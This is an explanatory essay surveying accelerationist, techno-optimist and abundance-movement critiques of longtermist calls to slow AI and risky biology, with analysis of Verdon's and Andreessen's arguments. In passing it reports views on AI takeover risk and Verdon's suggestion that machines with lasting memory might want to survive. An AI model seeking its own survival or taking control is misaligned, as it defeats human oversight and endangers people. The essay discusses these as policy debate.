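# Accelerationist and techno-optimist critiques of longtermist caution

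## What do longtermists want to slow down, and who objects?

Longtermism, a term that dates from 2017, is the view that positively influencing the long-run future is a key moral priority. Many of those who adopted it belonged to effective altruism, a movement that began around 2009 with the aim of doing as much good as possible and at first focused on global poverty. Many longtermists fear that a few technologies, above all advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and engineered viruses, could end humanity's future, and they want those technologies to be developed slowly or under restrictions. Their critics include people who build or finance AI systems, writers on economic growth, philosophers and virologists.

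*The Case for Strong Longtermism*, by the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill (2021), gives the most exact statement of the view. They write that longtermists think we should be particularly concerned that the far future goes well. The far future, as they define it, is everything from roughly a century after a decision onward. A government that pays extra for a nuclear waste store so that it will stay sealed for ten thousand years is acting on a longtermist reason.

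Strong longtermism goes further, holding that far-future effects matter most in our most important choices. In Greaves and MacAskill's version, any option in these choices that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and it does much more good there than in the near future. They compare humanity to a teenager choosing what to study, who should care less about the fun of the next few months than about the decades the choice will shape. A strong longtermist with a fortune to give away would choose between malaria nets and an early-warning system for pandemics mainly by their effects on later centuries. She could still think the nets were a good use of money while believing that something else would do far more good.

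The longtermist case relies on expected value, the sum of the values of possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Bed nets save about one life for every $4,000, so a gift of $100 has an expected value of 0.025 lives, the same as a one-in-forty chance of saving somebody. Huge outcomes can dominate such a sum even when they are unlikely. If you expect 10 billion people per century for a million years, but allow a 1% chance of a trillion per century for 100 million years, that 1% alone multiplies the expected number of future people by about a hundred. Greaves and MacAskill concede that their argument may depend on taking very small probabilities at face value, and many of the critics would reject that step.

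The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Existential Risks* (2002), defines an existential risk as one where a bad outcome would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". A virus engineered to spread unnoticed and then kill everyone is an example. The second half of the definition covers disasters that people survive, such as a totalitarian regime that takes over the whole world and never falls. The Second World War does not qualify, because humanity recovered. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, adds that humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, so the catastrophe is dying out too early.

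Bostrom concluded from his definition that it would be an existential disaster if humanity never developed an advanced technological civilisation, an outcome he called "technological arrest". This fits poorly with the picture of longtermists as enemies of technology.

### What the cautious ask for

Most technologies become safe through trial and error. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose book *The Precipice* (2020) introduced a wider public to existential risk, said in an interview with Andy Fitch that humanity has done a great job of this, because accidents provide data and the political will to change something. An existential catastrophe would leave nobody to learn from it. Ord concludes that people have to manage these dangers in advance, with less evidence than scientists are used to. He admits that institutions told never to fail may overreach.

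For AI, this means slowing work on "frontier" models, the most capable ones. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, points out that companies could stop building anything more powerful tomorrow while customers and researchers kept using today's systems. In 2026, slowing gains in capability without stopping them is called "pacing". Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, report that more than 1,300 employees of American frontier companies signed an open letter asking the government to support an international effort to develop the tools for it. The signatories were thinking especially of the stage at which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at the AI company Anthropic but writes for himself, uses the term "capability restraint" in *On restraining AI development for the sake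 of safety* (2026) for the general ability to steer or hold back AI development when safety requires it.

In biology, longtermists want to slow a narrower range of work. Their concern is some gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that give an organism new or stronger properties, where the result could be a more dangerous pathogen. Bostrom cited a case in which Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive virus to control mice accidentally produced a strain of mousepox that killed every unvaccinated animal it infected and half of those vaccinated against the disease. Mousepox does not affect people, but scientists suspected that a similar change would make human smallpox deadlier, and the researchers had already published their work. Many biosecurity specialists who take no position on the far future also want limits on such experiments.

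Bostrom doubted that outright bans would hold. A country can tolerate some smuggling of ozone-destroying chemicals, but a single breach of a ban on self-replicating weapons could be disastrous. He proposed instead to change the order in which technologies arrive by speeding up protective ones relative to dangerous ones, which he called differential technological development. Governments would push vaccines, antiviral drugs, sensors and protective gear, and delay biological weapons agents for as long as they could. He also wanted to speed up superintelligence, an AI far cleverer than any human, reasoning that humanity would have to face its dangers at some point anyway and that it would help with the others.

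Few longtermists want technology as a whole to slow down. Ord told Fitch that technology's overall benefits have far exceeded its everyday risks. MacAskill fears a long technological stagnation, which he says "could increase the risks of extinction and permanent collapse" (quoted in Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*, an article hostile to longtermists and accelerationists alike). *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2025) discusses the common claim that humanity is living through a "time of perils", after which civilisation will either be stable or gone. Aschenbrenner had argued in 2020 that faster growth could shorten this dangerous period.

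People who favour caution on AI disagree with one another, sometimes bitterly. Not all of them are longtermists, since anyone who expects a disaster within ten years can want a slowdown for the sake of people now alive. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose 2025 book is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, want nations to enforce a global ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. Eli Lifland, writing for the forecasting group AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), wants a pause as soon as possible and then an international agreement. If China refused to join and raced ahead, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing to it. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic and the Dario of Lifland's title, favours pacing but calls a stop or pause "both infeasible and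 undesirable".

Paul Christiano (2026), in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, thinks companies should probably slow down now so that they can put in place the security and risk management needed for a sharper slowdown later. The blogger Scott Alexander backs a worldwide pause but objects to campaigns for single companies or countries to stop on their own, because he thinks they would hurt humanity's chances if the race continued regardless. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, answers that people helping to build something that might kill everyone need a very good reason not to stop.

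### Who counts, and what waiting costs

Much of what follows depends on two distinctions. The first is about whose lives count. An impersonal view counts the lives of all possible future people, while a person-affecting view counts only benefits and harms to particular people, usually those now alive. A 1% risk of extinction means 80 million expected deaths among the eight billion people now living, and a person-affecting view usually counts only those. An impersonal view also counts the people who would never be born. The smallest future population that Greaves and MacAskill tabulate is a hundred trillion, so the same 1% risk means a further trillion expected lives lost.

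Bostrom has reached different conclusions about delay depending on whose interests he counts. In 2003, reasoning as a utilitarian who counts everyone, he held that cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years (quoted in the Alignment Forum's *Existential risk* entry). In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he counted only existing people and found that, under many assumptions, the best course is to move quickly to AI of human-level generality and then pause briefly before full deployment. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, a long-time admirer of Bostrom, classed the new paper as accelerationism and called that position abhorrent. Bostrom says he has left the impersonal analysis, which counts everyone, for future work, so the two results do not contradict each other.

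The other distinction is between state risks and transition risks. A state risk accumulates for as long as a situation lasts. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* gives the example of an asteroid, which is more likely to have struck the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. A transition risk, or step risk, comes from passing through a change, such as the arrival of the first superintelligent AI, and waiting does not in itself add to it. In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, Stephen McAleese (2022) roughly estimated the tradeoff between the two. He took Ord's estimate that natural disasters carry an existential risk of one in 10,000 per century, or 0.0001% per year, and guessed that each extra year of safety research would cut the risk from AI by about one percentage point. If AI and natural disasters were the only threats to humanity, a year's delay would remove ten thousand times more risk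 than it added.

That ratio depends on McAleese's assumption that the chance of catastrophe would have been 50% if superintelligence had arrived in 2022, and that it falls in a straight line over fifty years. He calls both figures very uncertain. People also face human-made dangers while they wait. Nuclear war is a state risk too, and an engineered pandemic might come before AI could help prevent it. By his rule, hurrying would be safer if the other dangers added more than about one percentage point of risk a year.

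### The critics and their charges

The loudest critics are the effective accelerationists, or e/acc, a movement that began online in 2022 and wants AI and other technology developed as fast as possible with little central control. Its best-known founder, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, posts as "Beff Jezos". Its followers dismiss people who urge caution as "decels". A closely related group, the techno-optimists, regards technology as the main source of human progress and believes that holding it back does harm. They take their name from a 2023 manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen.

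Writers on progress and abundance study why housing, energy, science and infrastructure have become slow and expensive, and most of them blame rules and bottlenecks. As a group, they are hard to classify as for or against slowing AI. Fist and Khan, who work at the Institute for Progress, a think tank in this camp, say that slowing AI "should not be taken lightly" but urge the government to prepare for having to do it.

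Followers of the philosopher Karl Popper make an older argument, based on his view that all knowledge may be mistaken and grows when people find and correct its errors (fallibilism). The physicist David Deutsch, the most prominent of those who apply it here, argues that nobody can forecast future dangers or their remedies because nobody can know today what people will discover tomorrow, so safety lies in solving problems quickly. The fifth group, working life scientists, mostly does not object to longtermism itself. Virologists who handle dangerous pathogens object to particular rules, which they say would obstruct the research behind vaccines and outbreak warnings.

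These critics make four charges, though few make all of them. One is that caution forgoes large benefits, which economists call the opportunity cost of delay. Bostrom notes that about 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes. If advanced AI could prevent many of those deaths, each year of delay would mean the deaths of people who could have been saved. Another charge is that the case for caution depends on forecasts nobody can make. Verdon puts the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI at "zero or near zero", while Christiano thinks the chance of a takeover by AI systems would be roughly 50% if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could. There is no record of past cases to settle the disagreement.

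Accelerationists also suspect regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the firms it is meant to control. A costly safety rule burdens a start-up more than a large company, so their wariness is understandable when OpenAI and Anthropic publicly support a letter about pacing their own field. But frightened companies would support it too, so their support proves little by itself.

The last objection is that slowing down creates its own dangers. Verdon says that "deceleration is the real killer". *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, a post by wolajacy (2026) on the discussion forum LessWrong, argues more narrowly that investment drives much of the current progress in AI and that investors who are scared off may not return, so a pause could turn into a long slump. Wolajacy thinks that never building superintelligence would be worse than taking a moderate existential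 risk.

Other critics also care about humanity's whole future. In *Stubborn Attachments* (2018), the economist Tyler Cowen refuses to discount the welfare of distant generations, and for that reason wants to put sustained economic growth ahead of nearly everything else. Verdon says that effective altruism and e/acc "align on quite a few things". He too wants a larger civilisation spread across space, and says he wants to minimise existential risk, though to life in general rather than to humans in particular.

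Truthdig calls the disagreement between accelerationists and longtermists a family dispute. The article's author opposes both and so has reason to stress the likeness, but the two sides do agree on the value of a vast future. They differ over what that future is for: Verdon measures success by the scale and energy use of civilisation, while longtermists usually measure it by how well its members live. They differ more sharply over how likely AI is to end civilisation, and over what to do if the danger turns out to be real. In that case, many longtermists would turn to governments, while most accelerationists would still trust competition and want many powerful AI systems in many hands so that the good ones could check the bad.

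## What do effective accelerationists and techno-optimists argue?

Guillaume Verdon announced effective accelerationism, or "e/acc" (pronounced "ee-ack"), on Twitter in May 2022 under a pseudonym. According to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, the reception was mixed. Several users asked what "e/acc" was, and the political scientist Samo Burja complained that accelerationism had become a buzzword. Forbes later published Verdon's real name, according to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*.

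Verdon described the movement's origins in a live conversation in March 2023, preserved as diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023). He and a few other anonymous users, including one called bayeslord, used to meet in Twitter's audio chatrooms to talk about the meaning of life. They "started ripping on EAs [effective altruists] and AI safety", and on what he called the "hallmonitor complex" of people who want to control how others live. The movement's name mocks effective altruism by borrowing its first word, since the founders thought the way to do the most good was to speed up.

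The word "accelerationism" predates effective accelerationism. The British philosopher Nick Land had already written of capitalism and technology as one process that feeds on itself, and the founders credit him with the idea that capitalism is a form of intelligence. Some recruits traced the movement further back, to the extropians, a libertarian group who hoped technology would overcome human limits. Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* finds in the movement everything the extropians used to discuss on their mailing lists, from mind uploading to space settlement.

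### From thermodynamics to free markets

Jezos and bayeslord (2022) give the fullest early statement of the doctrine in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, a list of points they say they put together quickly. They start with free energy, which is energy that can do work, such as that in sunlight or food. Living things use it to maintain and copy themselves, and give off waste heat, which raises entropy (roughly, a measure of how far energy has spread out and become useless). They borrow the physicist Jeremy England's idea of "dissipative adaptation", in which matter under a flow of energy rearranges itself to absorb more. They infer that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy and uses it to produce more entropy.

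The word "exponentially" refers to a real result in statistical physics, the Crooks fluctuation theorem. It compares the probability that a process runs forwards with the probability that the same process runs backwards:

P(forwards) / P(backwards) = e^(ΔS/k)

Here ΔS is the entropy that the process produces and k is a physical constant. A process that produces entropy of 10k is about 22,000 times as likely as its reverse. For something the size of an egg, the ratio is so large that nobody sees one unscramble.

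However, the theorem does not rank different futures by how much entropy they produce. Barriers also affect what happens, so a can of petrol can sit in a garage for years even though burning it would produce a great deal of entropy. The formula does not favour intelligence either. A forest fire, for example, uses up free energy much faster than the forest does. The claim that physics pushes matter towards greater and smarter civilisations is therefore a conjecture that England's work does not prove.

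Jezos and bayeslord treat evolution as a special case of this tendency, since living things that copy themselves capture more energy. In their account, intelligence speeds up the process by letting an organism spot useful patterns within its lifetime. They describe companies and states as "meta-organisms" that compete for resources, which under capitalism tend to go to those that are useful to civilisation as a whole. A market, in their view, is a kind of distributed mind that no one person directs. They want to help the process along, which they call following the "will of the universe".

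Jezos and bayeslord base their argument for competition on a theorem in genetics by the statistician Ronald Fisher. When members of a population grow at different rates, selection raises the average rate at a speed equal to the variance of those rates. Suppose half the firms in an industry grow by 1% a year and the other half by 3%. The average is 2% and the variance is 0.0001, so the average begins to rise by 0.01 percentage points a year as the faster firms take a larger share. If the rates were 0% and 4%, the average would start at the same 2% but rise four times as fast. They conclude that a society improves faster when people try very different things, and that heavy regulation slows improvement by making everyone alike.

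They also doubt that anyone could regulate well. They argue that officials work with crude models of how people will respond, that information gets garbled on its way up to them, and that one corrupt person at the top can spoil the whole system. They think even total surveillance would not help, because society is too chaotic to be captured by any model humans can understand. When a new technology appears, they would let people discover its uses through the market.

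These are serious objections to a ministry that tries to choose which medicines or programs people should invent. They are weaker against a single limit, because forbidding one dangerous experiment takes far less knowledge than running an economy. Fisher's theorem also assumes that the population survives. Selection can weed out a badly run firm, but it can't work after one firm's mistake has killed everybody.

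Verdon's best answer is that whoever enforces the limit may be the greater threat. In Manifold's *Beff Jezos and Effective Accelerationism*, a July 2026 interview with the physicist Steve Hsu, he called a huge gap in AI capabilities "the greatest danger", because a company or country far ahead of the others could predict what they would do and dominate them. He therefore wants to spread AI as widely as possible, largely through open source, meaning models that anyone can download and run. He accepts that open source is "not perfect". Spreading a capability also gives it to people who would misuse it, so his remedy works only if defenders can use it at least as well as attackers. But the fear of concentrated power does not depend on thermodynamics, and longtermists who worry about a permanent world dictatorship share it.

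### Does the universe's direction give anyone a reason?

A reader's comment under *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* describes a doctor who refuses to treat a woman's cancer because, he says, the universe wills her death and her body will return useful nitrogen to the soil. Nobody would accept this reasoning, even if he were right about the nitrogen, because the fact that something tends to happen does not mean that it should.

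An accelerationist could reply that the woman's death does nothing for intelligence or civilisation, whereas curing her might. This is fair, but it assumes that intelligence and civilisation are worth having, which the physics does not show. A contributor to the forum thread *What are some good critiques of e/acc* complains that accelerationists faced with the objection change the subject and say that fighting the universe is pointless because you will lose. The contributor finds this cowardly in a movement that presents itself as brave. This is an opponent's account of other people's conversations, so it may be unfair to some accelerationists.

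Verdon gave a different answer in 2026. When rationalists (a community centred on Berkeley that has long worried about AI) ask him why he wants to maximise suffering, he asks them what suffering is. He says it isn't "an objective thing" from a physicist's standpoint. He considers the amount of free energy a civilisation captures a better measure of its progress, because he can derive it from the equations of physics. But a quantity can be easy to define and still not be worth maximising. For example, body weight is more objective than happiness, but doctors don't try to maximise their patients' weight.

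Verdon takes a more plausible position in the same interview. He calls life an "extremely rare" and "extremely precious" state of matter and says he wants civilisation to last as long as it can. If he starts from that value, physics can help show what would promote it, and energy may well matter a great deal. Longtermists would agree with most of this. The remaining dispute is whether developing AI as fast as possible makes civilisation more likely to last, which thermodynamics does not settle.

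Verdon also told Hsu that progress is "inevitable" and that nobody can stop it. If so, it is unclear why progress needs a movement. He seems to mean that the general direction is fixed but the speed and route are not, since he speaks of "fluctuations" and says people can at least avoid harming themselves or causing unnecessary suffering. But if people can choose the route, they can also choose a slower and safer one, so inevitability is not an argument against caution.

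He makes the tension worse with another argument, about "hyperstition", his word for the way people bring about outcomes by dwelling on them. He says someone obsessed with bioweapons starts exploring dangerous viruses, and then one leaks from the laboratory. He thinks Anthropic brought trouble on itself in the same way, by training models on cyberattacks. The virus example is a good one, but the harm in it comes from making the virus. People who only worry about viruses want fewer of them made, so they don't add to the danger.

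### Andreessen's two essays

Marc Andreessen, who co-founded the browser company Netscape and later a venture capital firm, reached similar conclusions with almost no appeal to physics. His firm, a16z, published his essay *Why AI Will Save the World* in June 2023. Shin (2023), in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’*, reported that Andreessen was responding to what he called a "hysterical freakout" in Washington. He argues that intelligence improves almost everything people care about, from health to the settling of disputes, and that AI will give everyone more of it. He therefore calls developing and spreading AI "a moral obligation". Disconnect, a newsletter critical of the technology industry, noted that he also promises that humanity will reach the stars, and called this the usual "nod to longtermism".

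Andreessen discusses five fears about AI and dismisses four. He argues that machines will not cause lasting unemployment because they make goods cheaper, and people spend the savings on other things, which creates new work. He also argues that inequality will not soar, because a firm makes the most money by selling to everybody. He sees the demand to keep AI from producing harmful speech as an attempt at censorship. He calls the fear that AI will kill everyone a "category error" because a program is mathematics that people own and control, and it has no wishes.

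Andreessen accepts the fifth fear, that AI will help criminals, terrorists and hostile governments. But he argues that most of what they might do is already illegal, and he would also use AI to strengthen cyberdefence and biological defence. The cryptocurrency developer Vitalik Buterin later built a milder programme, d/acc, around speeding up defence. Andreessen's greatest fear is China, whose government he expects to use AI to control its population and to export that system. He wants America to win the AI race by moving as fast as it can.

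Andreessen's toaster comparison does not address the argument he is attacking. People who fear advanced AI generally worry that a system will competently pursue a slightly wrong goal, not that it will come alive. Such a system need not feel anything, just as a chess program can take your queen without wanting to win. Verdon does not share Andreessen's confidence. He told Hsu that current systems have little interest in their own survival because they start afresh each time, but that machines with lasting memory might come to want to survive.

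Andreessen makes a stronger point when he asks what evidence would show that the danger is real or unreal, and how anyone would know they were getting close to it. Those who want restrictions should answer, but so should he, since he offers no test that would show AI had become too dangerous to speed up. He also accuses AI safety researchers of being paid to spread alarm and calls their movement a cult. If their pay is a reason to discount their warnings, readers should also discount his essay, which ends with his firm's promise to back as many AI developers as it can.

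In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, published in October, Andreessen (2023) argues that societies must "grow or die" and that growth comes from more people, more natural resources or better technology. Because rich countries' populations are shrinking and resources are limited, he says, growth must come from technology. Drawing on the economist Friedrich Hayek, he argues that producers learn from prices what buyers want, and that no central planner could gather that knowledge. He also cites William Nordhaus's finding that inventors keep about 2% of the value of their inventions, with the rest going to everyone else, and concludes that innovation is philanthropic by a ratio of 50 to 1.

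Much of this is ordinary economics, and the part about productivity and living standards is well established. But his claim that a sale happens only if buyer and seller both gain leaves out anyone else the product may harm. A coal-fired power station can benefit its owners and customers while harming the people who breathe its smoke. The danger that longtermists fear most is an extreme case, because nobody could sue or boycott a company that had caused human extinction. Nordhaus's figure describes inventions that people survived and benefited from, so it doesn't show how harmful a new one could be.

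Andreessen believes that more technology can solve any material problem, including problems that technology has caused. He gives good examples, such as the Green Revolution for hunger and vaccines for pandemics, but in each case enough people survived the problem to solve it. He wants the population to grow to 50 billion or more and spread to other planets, and by that standard extinction would be the worst possible outcome. Yet he puts "existential risk" first in a list of names for what he calls a campaign of demoralisation "against technology and against life". The list also includes sustainability, tech ethics, risk management and the precautionary principle, the rule that governments should restrict a possibly harmful activity before anyone has proved the harm. He says this principle would have prevented nearly all progress since the discovery of fire, but he does not explain why concern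 about human extinction belongs on the same list as corporate social responsibility.

He closes with a list of "patron saints" that includes Beff Jezos, bayeslord, Nick Land, David Deutsch and John Galt, a character in a novel by Ayn Rand.

Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) reported that Andreessen, who wrote the manifesto, had the ear of Senate leader Chuck Schumer and was about to speak at Schumer's forum on AI. It also mentioned critics, many of them academics, who thought that accelerationists and those who wanted a pause were both exaggerating what AI could do. Meyer (2023), in *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials*, objected to his claim that it was neither. Meyer has a point about the politics, since the manifesto names socialism and bureaucracy as enemies. Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto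 hurts his own cause* (2023) argued that he "jumps the shark" near the end and so spoils a case many readers would find attractive. 404 Media's *Marc Andreesen manifesto says AI regulation is a form of murder* accused him of fighting a strawman, because most reasonable people like technology in general. That is mostly right about the opening lines, but less so about AI, where some people do want the most advanced work to stop.

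### Is slowing AI a form of killing?

In the manifesto, Andreessen says that any slowdown in AI will lead to deaths. He calls it "a form of murder" when people die because the AI that could have saved them was prevented from existing.

Most people think killing someone is worse than letting her die. If a woman is drowning, a man who watches from the beach lets her die, while a man who pushed her in has killed her. A man who holds back the lifeguard doesn't fit neatly into either category, but most of us would judge him almost as harshly as the man who pushed her. A government that bans a life-saving technology closely resembles the man who holds back the lifeguard. Andreessen is right to the extent that officials who block a cure cannot defend themselves by saying they did nothing.

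The charge of murder does not fit a company that slows its own work, because such a company doesn't stop anyone else from saving lives. Drug firms often drop promising research without being accused of murder. If failing to save people were murder, spending money on a holiday instead of bed nets would be murder too. Some effective altruists come close to saying that such spending is wrong, but Andreessen shows no sign of agreeing with them.

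Murder is the wrong word even when a government slows AI. A murderer means to kill and has no good excuse. Drug regulators keep untested medicines from the sick, and some patients die as a result, but the regulators are trying to protect patients from drugs that might kill them. A government that holds back AI that could save lives, for fear of catastrophe, has the same kind of reason. It may be badly mistaken, and then the deaths are a terrible result of its mistake.

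The accusation also applies to people who hurry AI development. If advanced AI killed people, its builders would have caused those deaths more directly than a regulator causes the deaths Andreessen attributes to delay. Choosing between speed and caution requires comparing how many lives are at stake on each side and how likely each outcome is, and Andreessen makes no such estimate in either essay. He also writes of "any deceleration", although a limit on frontier models would lead only to deaths that existing systems could not have prevented.

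### What becomes of humans

Andreessen and Verdon are allies, but they disagree about humanity's place in the future. Andreessen insists that the machines "work for us" and that people will always be their masters. Verdon and bayeslord wrote in 2022 that e/acc has "no particular allegiance" to biological life, and that intelligence will have to move into other materials to spread to the stars. They compared the wish to keep humans at the centre with the old belief that the sun goes round the Earth, but they attributed this "post-humanist" view only to parts of the movement, including Verdon.

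Critics have taken it to mean that Verdon would not mind if AI killed everyone. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* calls this a smear, saying that he thinks a world with less consciousness would be worth less and does not expect AI to bring one about. Verdon and bayeslord had argued that unconscious "zombie" intelligences would lose out to conscious ones. They offered no evidence for this beyond the suggestion that consciousness appears once intelligence is large and complex enough. If they are wrong, a civilisation of machines that felt nothing could capture more free energy than ours does, and so score higher on Verdon's measure of progress.

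In 2026, Hsu asked Verdon what he would say to someone for whom nothing could make up for the loss of humanity. Verdon replied that natural selection gave us the urge to preserve our own genes, and that one has to step outside the game and look at the whole. But natural selection also gave us the urge to survive and prosper that makes a lasting civilisation attractive. If an evolutionary origin discredits loyalty to humans, it also discredits much of Verdon's ideal.

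He sees several possible futures. Humans who stay exactly as they are will gradually fall behind and die out. Others might change their genes quickly, perhaps with guidance from AI, or merge with machines through implants and wearable devices. Some machines will have no connection with humans. He expects all of these to happen and says he is "at peace" with that, though he also told Hsu that he wants a "symbiotic outcome" in which neither side lives off the other. He warned that a culture of people eager to unplug machines or bomb data centres could start the war they fear.

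The commenter on LessWrong thinks the real disagreement is over whether markets make AI behave well towards people. Verdon believes they do, because trade requires each side to be useful to the other and so turns self-interest into something like altruism. This works as long as each side has something the other wants. But Verdon also expects unaltered humans to become less and less fit for their surroundings, and he does not explain what they could still offer in trade.

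## Is the abundance movement against longtermist caution?

Verdon and Andreessen defend speed in general, while writers on progress and abundance more narrowly oppose particular rules that they blame for slowing construction and discovery. Few of them object to caring about the far future. They clash with longtermists mostly over AI, where a new safety rule may look to them like another rule to remove, but they also disagree with one another about AI.

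### Progress studies, abundance and e/acc

The economist Tyler Cowen and Patrick Collison, who runs the payments company Stripe, called for a new field of "progress studies" in The Atlantic in 2019. Marginal Revolution's *We need a new science of progress* (2019), an excerpt posted on Cowen's blog, defines progress as the combination of economic, technological, scientific, cultural and organisational advances that has raised living standards over the past couple of centuries. Cowen and Collison wanted people to study how progress happens in order to speed it up. Jason Crawford, a former software engineer, founded The Roots of Progress, an institute that supports writers on the subject and holds a yearly conference, as he explained in Lux Capital's *Jason Crawford on the Techno-Humanist Manifesto* (2025).

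The abundance movement is younger and more political. The journalist Derek Thompson coined the phrase "abundance agenda" in 2022, according to The New Republic's *The Abundance Gang Has a Big AI Problem*, and he and Ezra Klein published *Abundance* in 2025. A producer of the movement's annual conference, writing in Breakthrough Journal (2026), traces it to the pandemic, when shortages and fast vaccines brought together campaigners for more housing (YIMBYs, for "yes in my back yard"), supporters of nuclear power and people who want governments to work better. New think tanks followed, including the Institute for Progress and the Abundance Institute.

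In *The EA-Progress Studies War is Here, and It’s a Constructive Dialogue!* (2024), an email exchange with Asterisk magazine editor Clara Collier, Crawford calls for faster environmental permits, more homes, a nuclear regulator that approves reactors, a drug regulator that makes medicines easier to develop, and more immigration. Most abundance groups would support much of this list. Effective accelerationists want to remove controls on AI itself, and Verdon puts the risk of catastrophe near zero. Crawford, however, thinks AI creates real risks that people should identify and reduce. Klein and Thompson concentrate on housing, energy, infrastructure and science, and devote little of their book to AI risk.

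### The cost that a review leaves out

These groups share an argument about why useful things are scarce. A building or power line often needs permission from several bodies, and any one of them can stop it. If a project needs five approvals and has a 90% chance of getting each, it has only a 59% chance of getting them all. Officials also tend to study the harm a project would do but not the harm of going without it. Neighbours will blame them for approving a bad building, while the people who would have lived in a good one may never know that it was delayed.

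For example, in 2021 the University of California approved a plan to house about 1,100 students and some homeless people at People's Park in Berkeley. Local groups sued under the state's environmental law, which requires public bodies to study a project's significant effects before approving it. A trial court sided with the university, but in February 2023 an appeal court ruled against the university because it had not considered other sites or studied the noise students might make. State legislators then changed the law so that noise from residents would no longer count as an environmental effect, and in June 2024 the California Supreme Court let the project go ahead.

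The appeal court's ruling therefore delayed the project for a little over fifteen months. For 1,100 students, that comes to about 1,400 student-years of housing. The university could consider the benefits of housing when it approved the plan, but the lawsuit was about whether it had studied the harms thoroughly enough. No student could have sued under the same law over the effects of the delay.

The case suggests that reviewers should ask what happens if nobody builds, but it does not show that governments should abolish environmental reviews. Some opponents cared about the park's history as a place of protest, and reviews have stopped projects that deserved to be stopped.

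The same question applies to AI. If developers had to prove a model safe before releasing it, the regulator would have a strong reason to worry about accidents and little reason to worry about the benefits people missed. But a university can deal with noisy students later, whereas extinction is permanent, and it makes sense to demand more proof from those who want to go ahead when the possible harm is that lasting and that large. Collier, who works among AI safety researchers, accepts that such caution can go wrong. She calls America's overregulation of nuclear power "a terrible policy mistake", thinks it grew out of reasonable fears of nuclear weapons, and can imagine her own side making a similar mistake.

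Abundance reforms may also reduce the benefits lost by slowing AI. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), from AI as Normal Technology, argues that better models may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years, and raises the question of whether testing can become faster and more efficient. If trials are holding up new medicines, improving them could help patients more than a better model would, and a government could do this while slowing work on the most powerful systems.

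### Why Cowen thinks the far future favours growth

Economists usually give future benefits less weight than present ones. At a 5% annual discount rate, a benefit a century away counts for less than 1% of the same benefit today. Cowen rejects discounting human welfare because a person's suffering matters no less if she is born later, and that is why *Stubborn Attachments* puts growth first.

Growth matters so much on this view because it compounds. An economy that grows at a rate g is (1 + g)^t times as large after t years:

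At 1% a year for a century: 1.01^100 ≈ 2.7

At 2% a year for a century: 1.02^100 ≈ 7.2

One extra percentage point of annual growth makes people in a hundred years more than two and a half times as rich as they would otherwise be. The gap in that year alone is worth about 4.5 times today's annual income. Discounted at 5% a year, it shrinks to about 3% of today's income, which a politician could reasonably ignore. Without discounting, few policies matter as much as raising growth.

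This overstates the gain in welfare, because an extra thousand dollars does less for a rich person than for a poor one. If each doubling of income adds the same amount to welfare, the faster-growing country gains about 1.4 extra doublings, which is still a great deal.

Cowen measures growth by a broader standard than national income, including leisure and the environment, and he would not violate basic human rights to get more of it. He also asks how to make civilisation more stable, because growth has to last for centuries to produce the benefits he expects. A longtermist could accept all of this and still argue that avoiding extinction comes first.

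### Crawford's search for the crux

In *Help me find the crux between EA/XR and Progress Studies*, Crawford (2021) asked effective altruists worried about existential risk (XR) which belief underlay their disagreement with progress writers. In his analogy, humanity is in a car, and both sides agree that the trip is good and that faster is better as long as nobody crashes. Longtermists think the driver needs a better grip on the wheel before speeding up. Progress writers think the car is already slowing down and mainly want to accelerate.

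He asked whether longtermists regard new technology as good unless shown otherwise, what moral progress would look like, and what they would do about the many people who oppose progress altogether. But he worried most that they would accept any sacrifice for any reduction in existential risk. He thought that ending poverty a century later than necessary would be close to a global catastrophe, and that allowing this for a tiny cut in the risk of extinction would be like giving in to "Pascal's Mugging", a thought experiment in which a stranger demands your money and promises an immense reward that he almost certainly can't deliver.

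Several people replied that they didn't think the probabilities were tiny. One guessed that AI safety researchers as a group could cut existential risk by about three percentage points. Another pointed out that the objection also applies to advocates of progress, who can justify their work by a tiny increase in growth that compounds for centuries. Both replies are good, but Crawford was asking what longtermists would do if the reduction were tiny, and on that they disagreed. When he asked whether cutting the risk by 0.001% would be worth a delay of 10,000 years, one person said yes in the abstract, while another would not accept a delay of ten million years for it.

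Most of the replies were about priorities. One commenter pointed out that the world spends about 2% of its income on research and development and almost nothing on preventing extinction, so extra money should achieve more if spent on preventing extinction. Ord's target for that spending, 0.1% of income, is about what people spend on ice cream, and the commenter estimated that it would be a thousand times the current amount. Another thought that energy, agriculture and most of medicine have little bearing on existential risk, so longtermists have no special reason to slow them. Even on AI, this second commenter said, people worried about the danger generally preferred funding safety research to a "diffuse and ineffective" attempt to slow the technology. That was in 2021, and many people worried about AI have since changed their minds.

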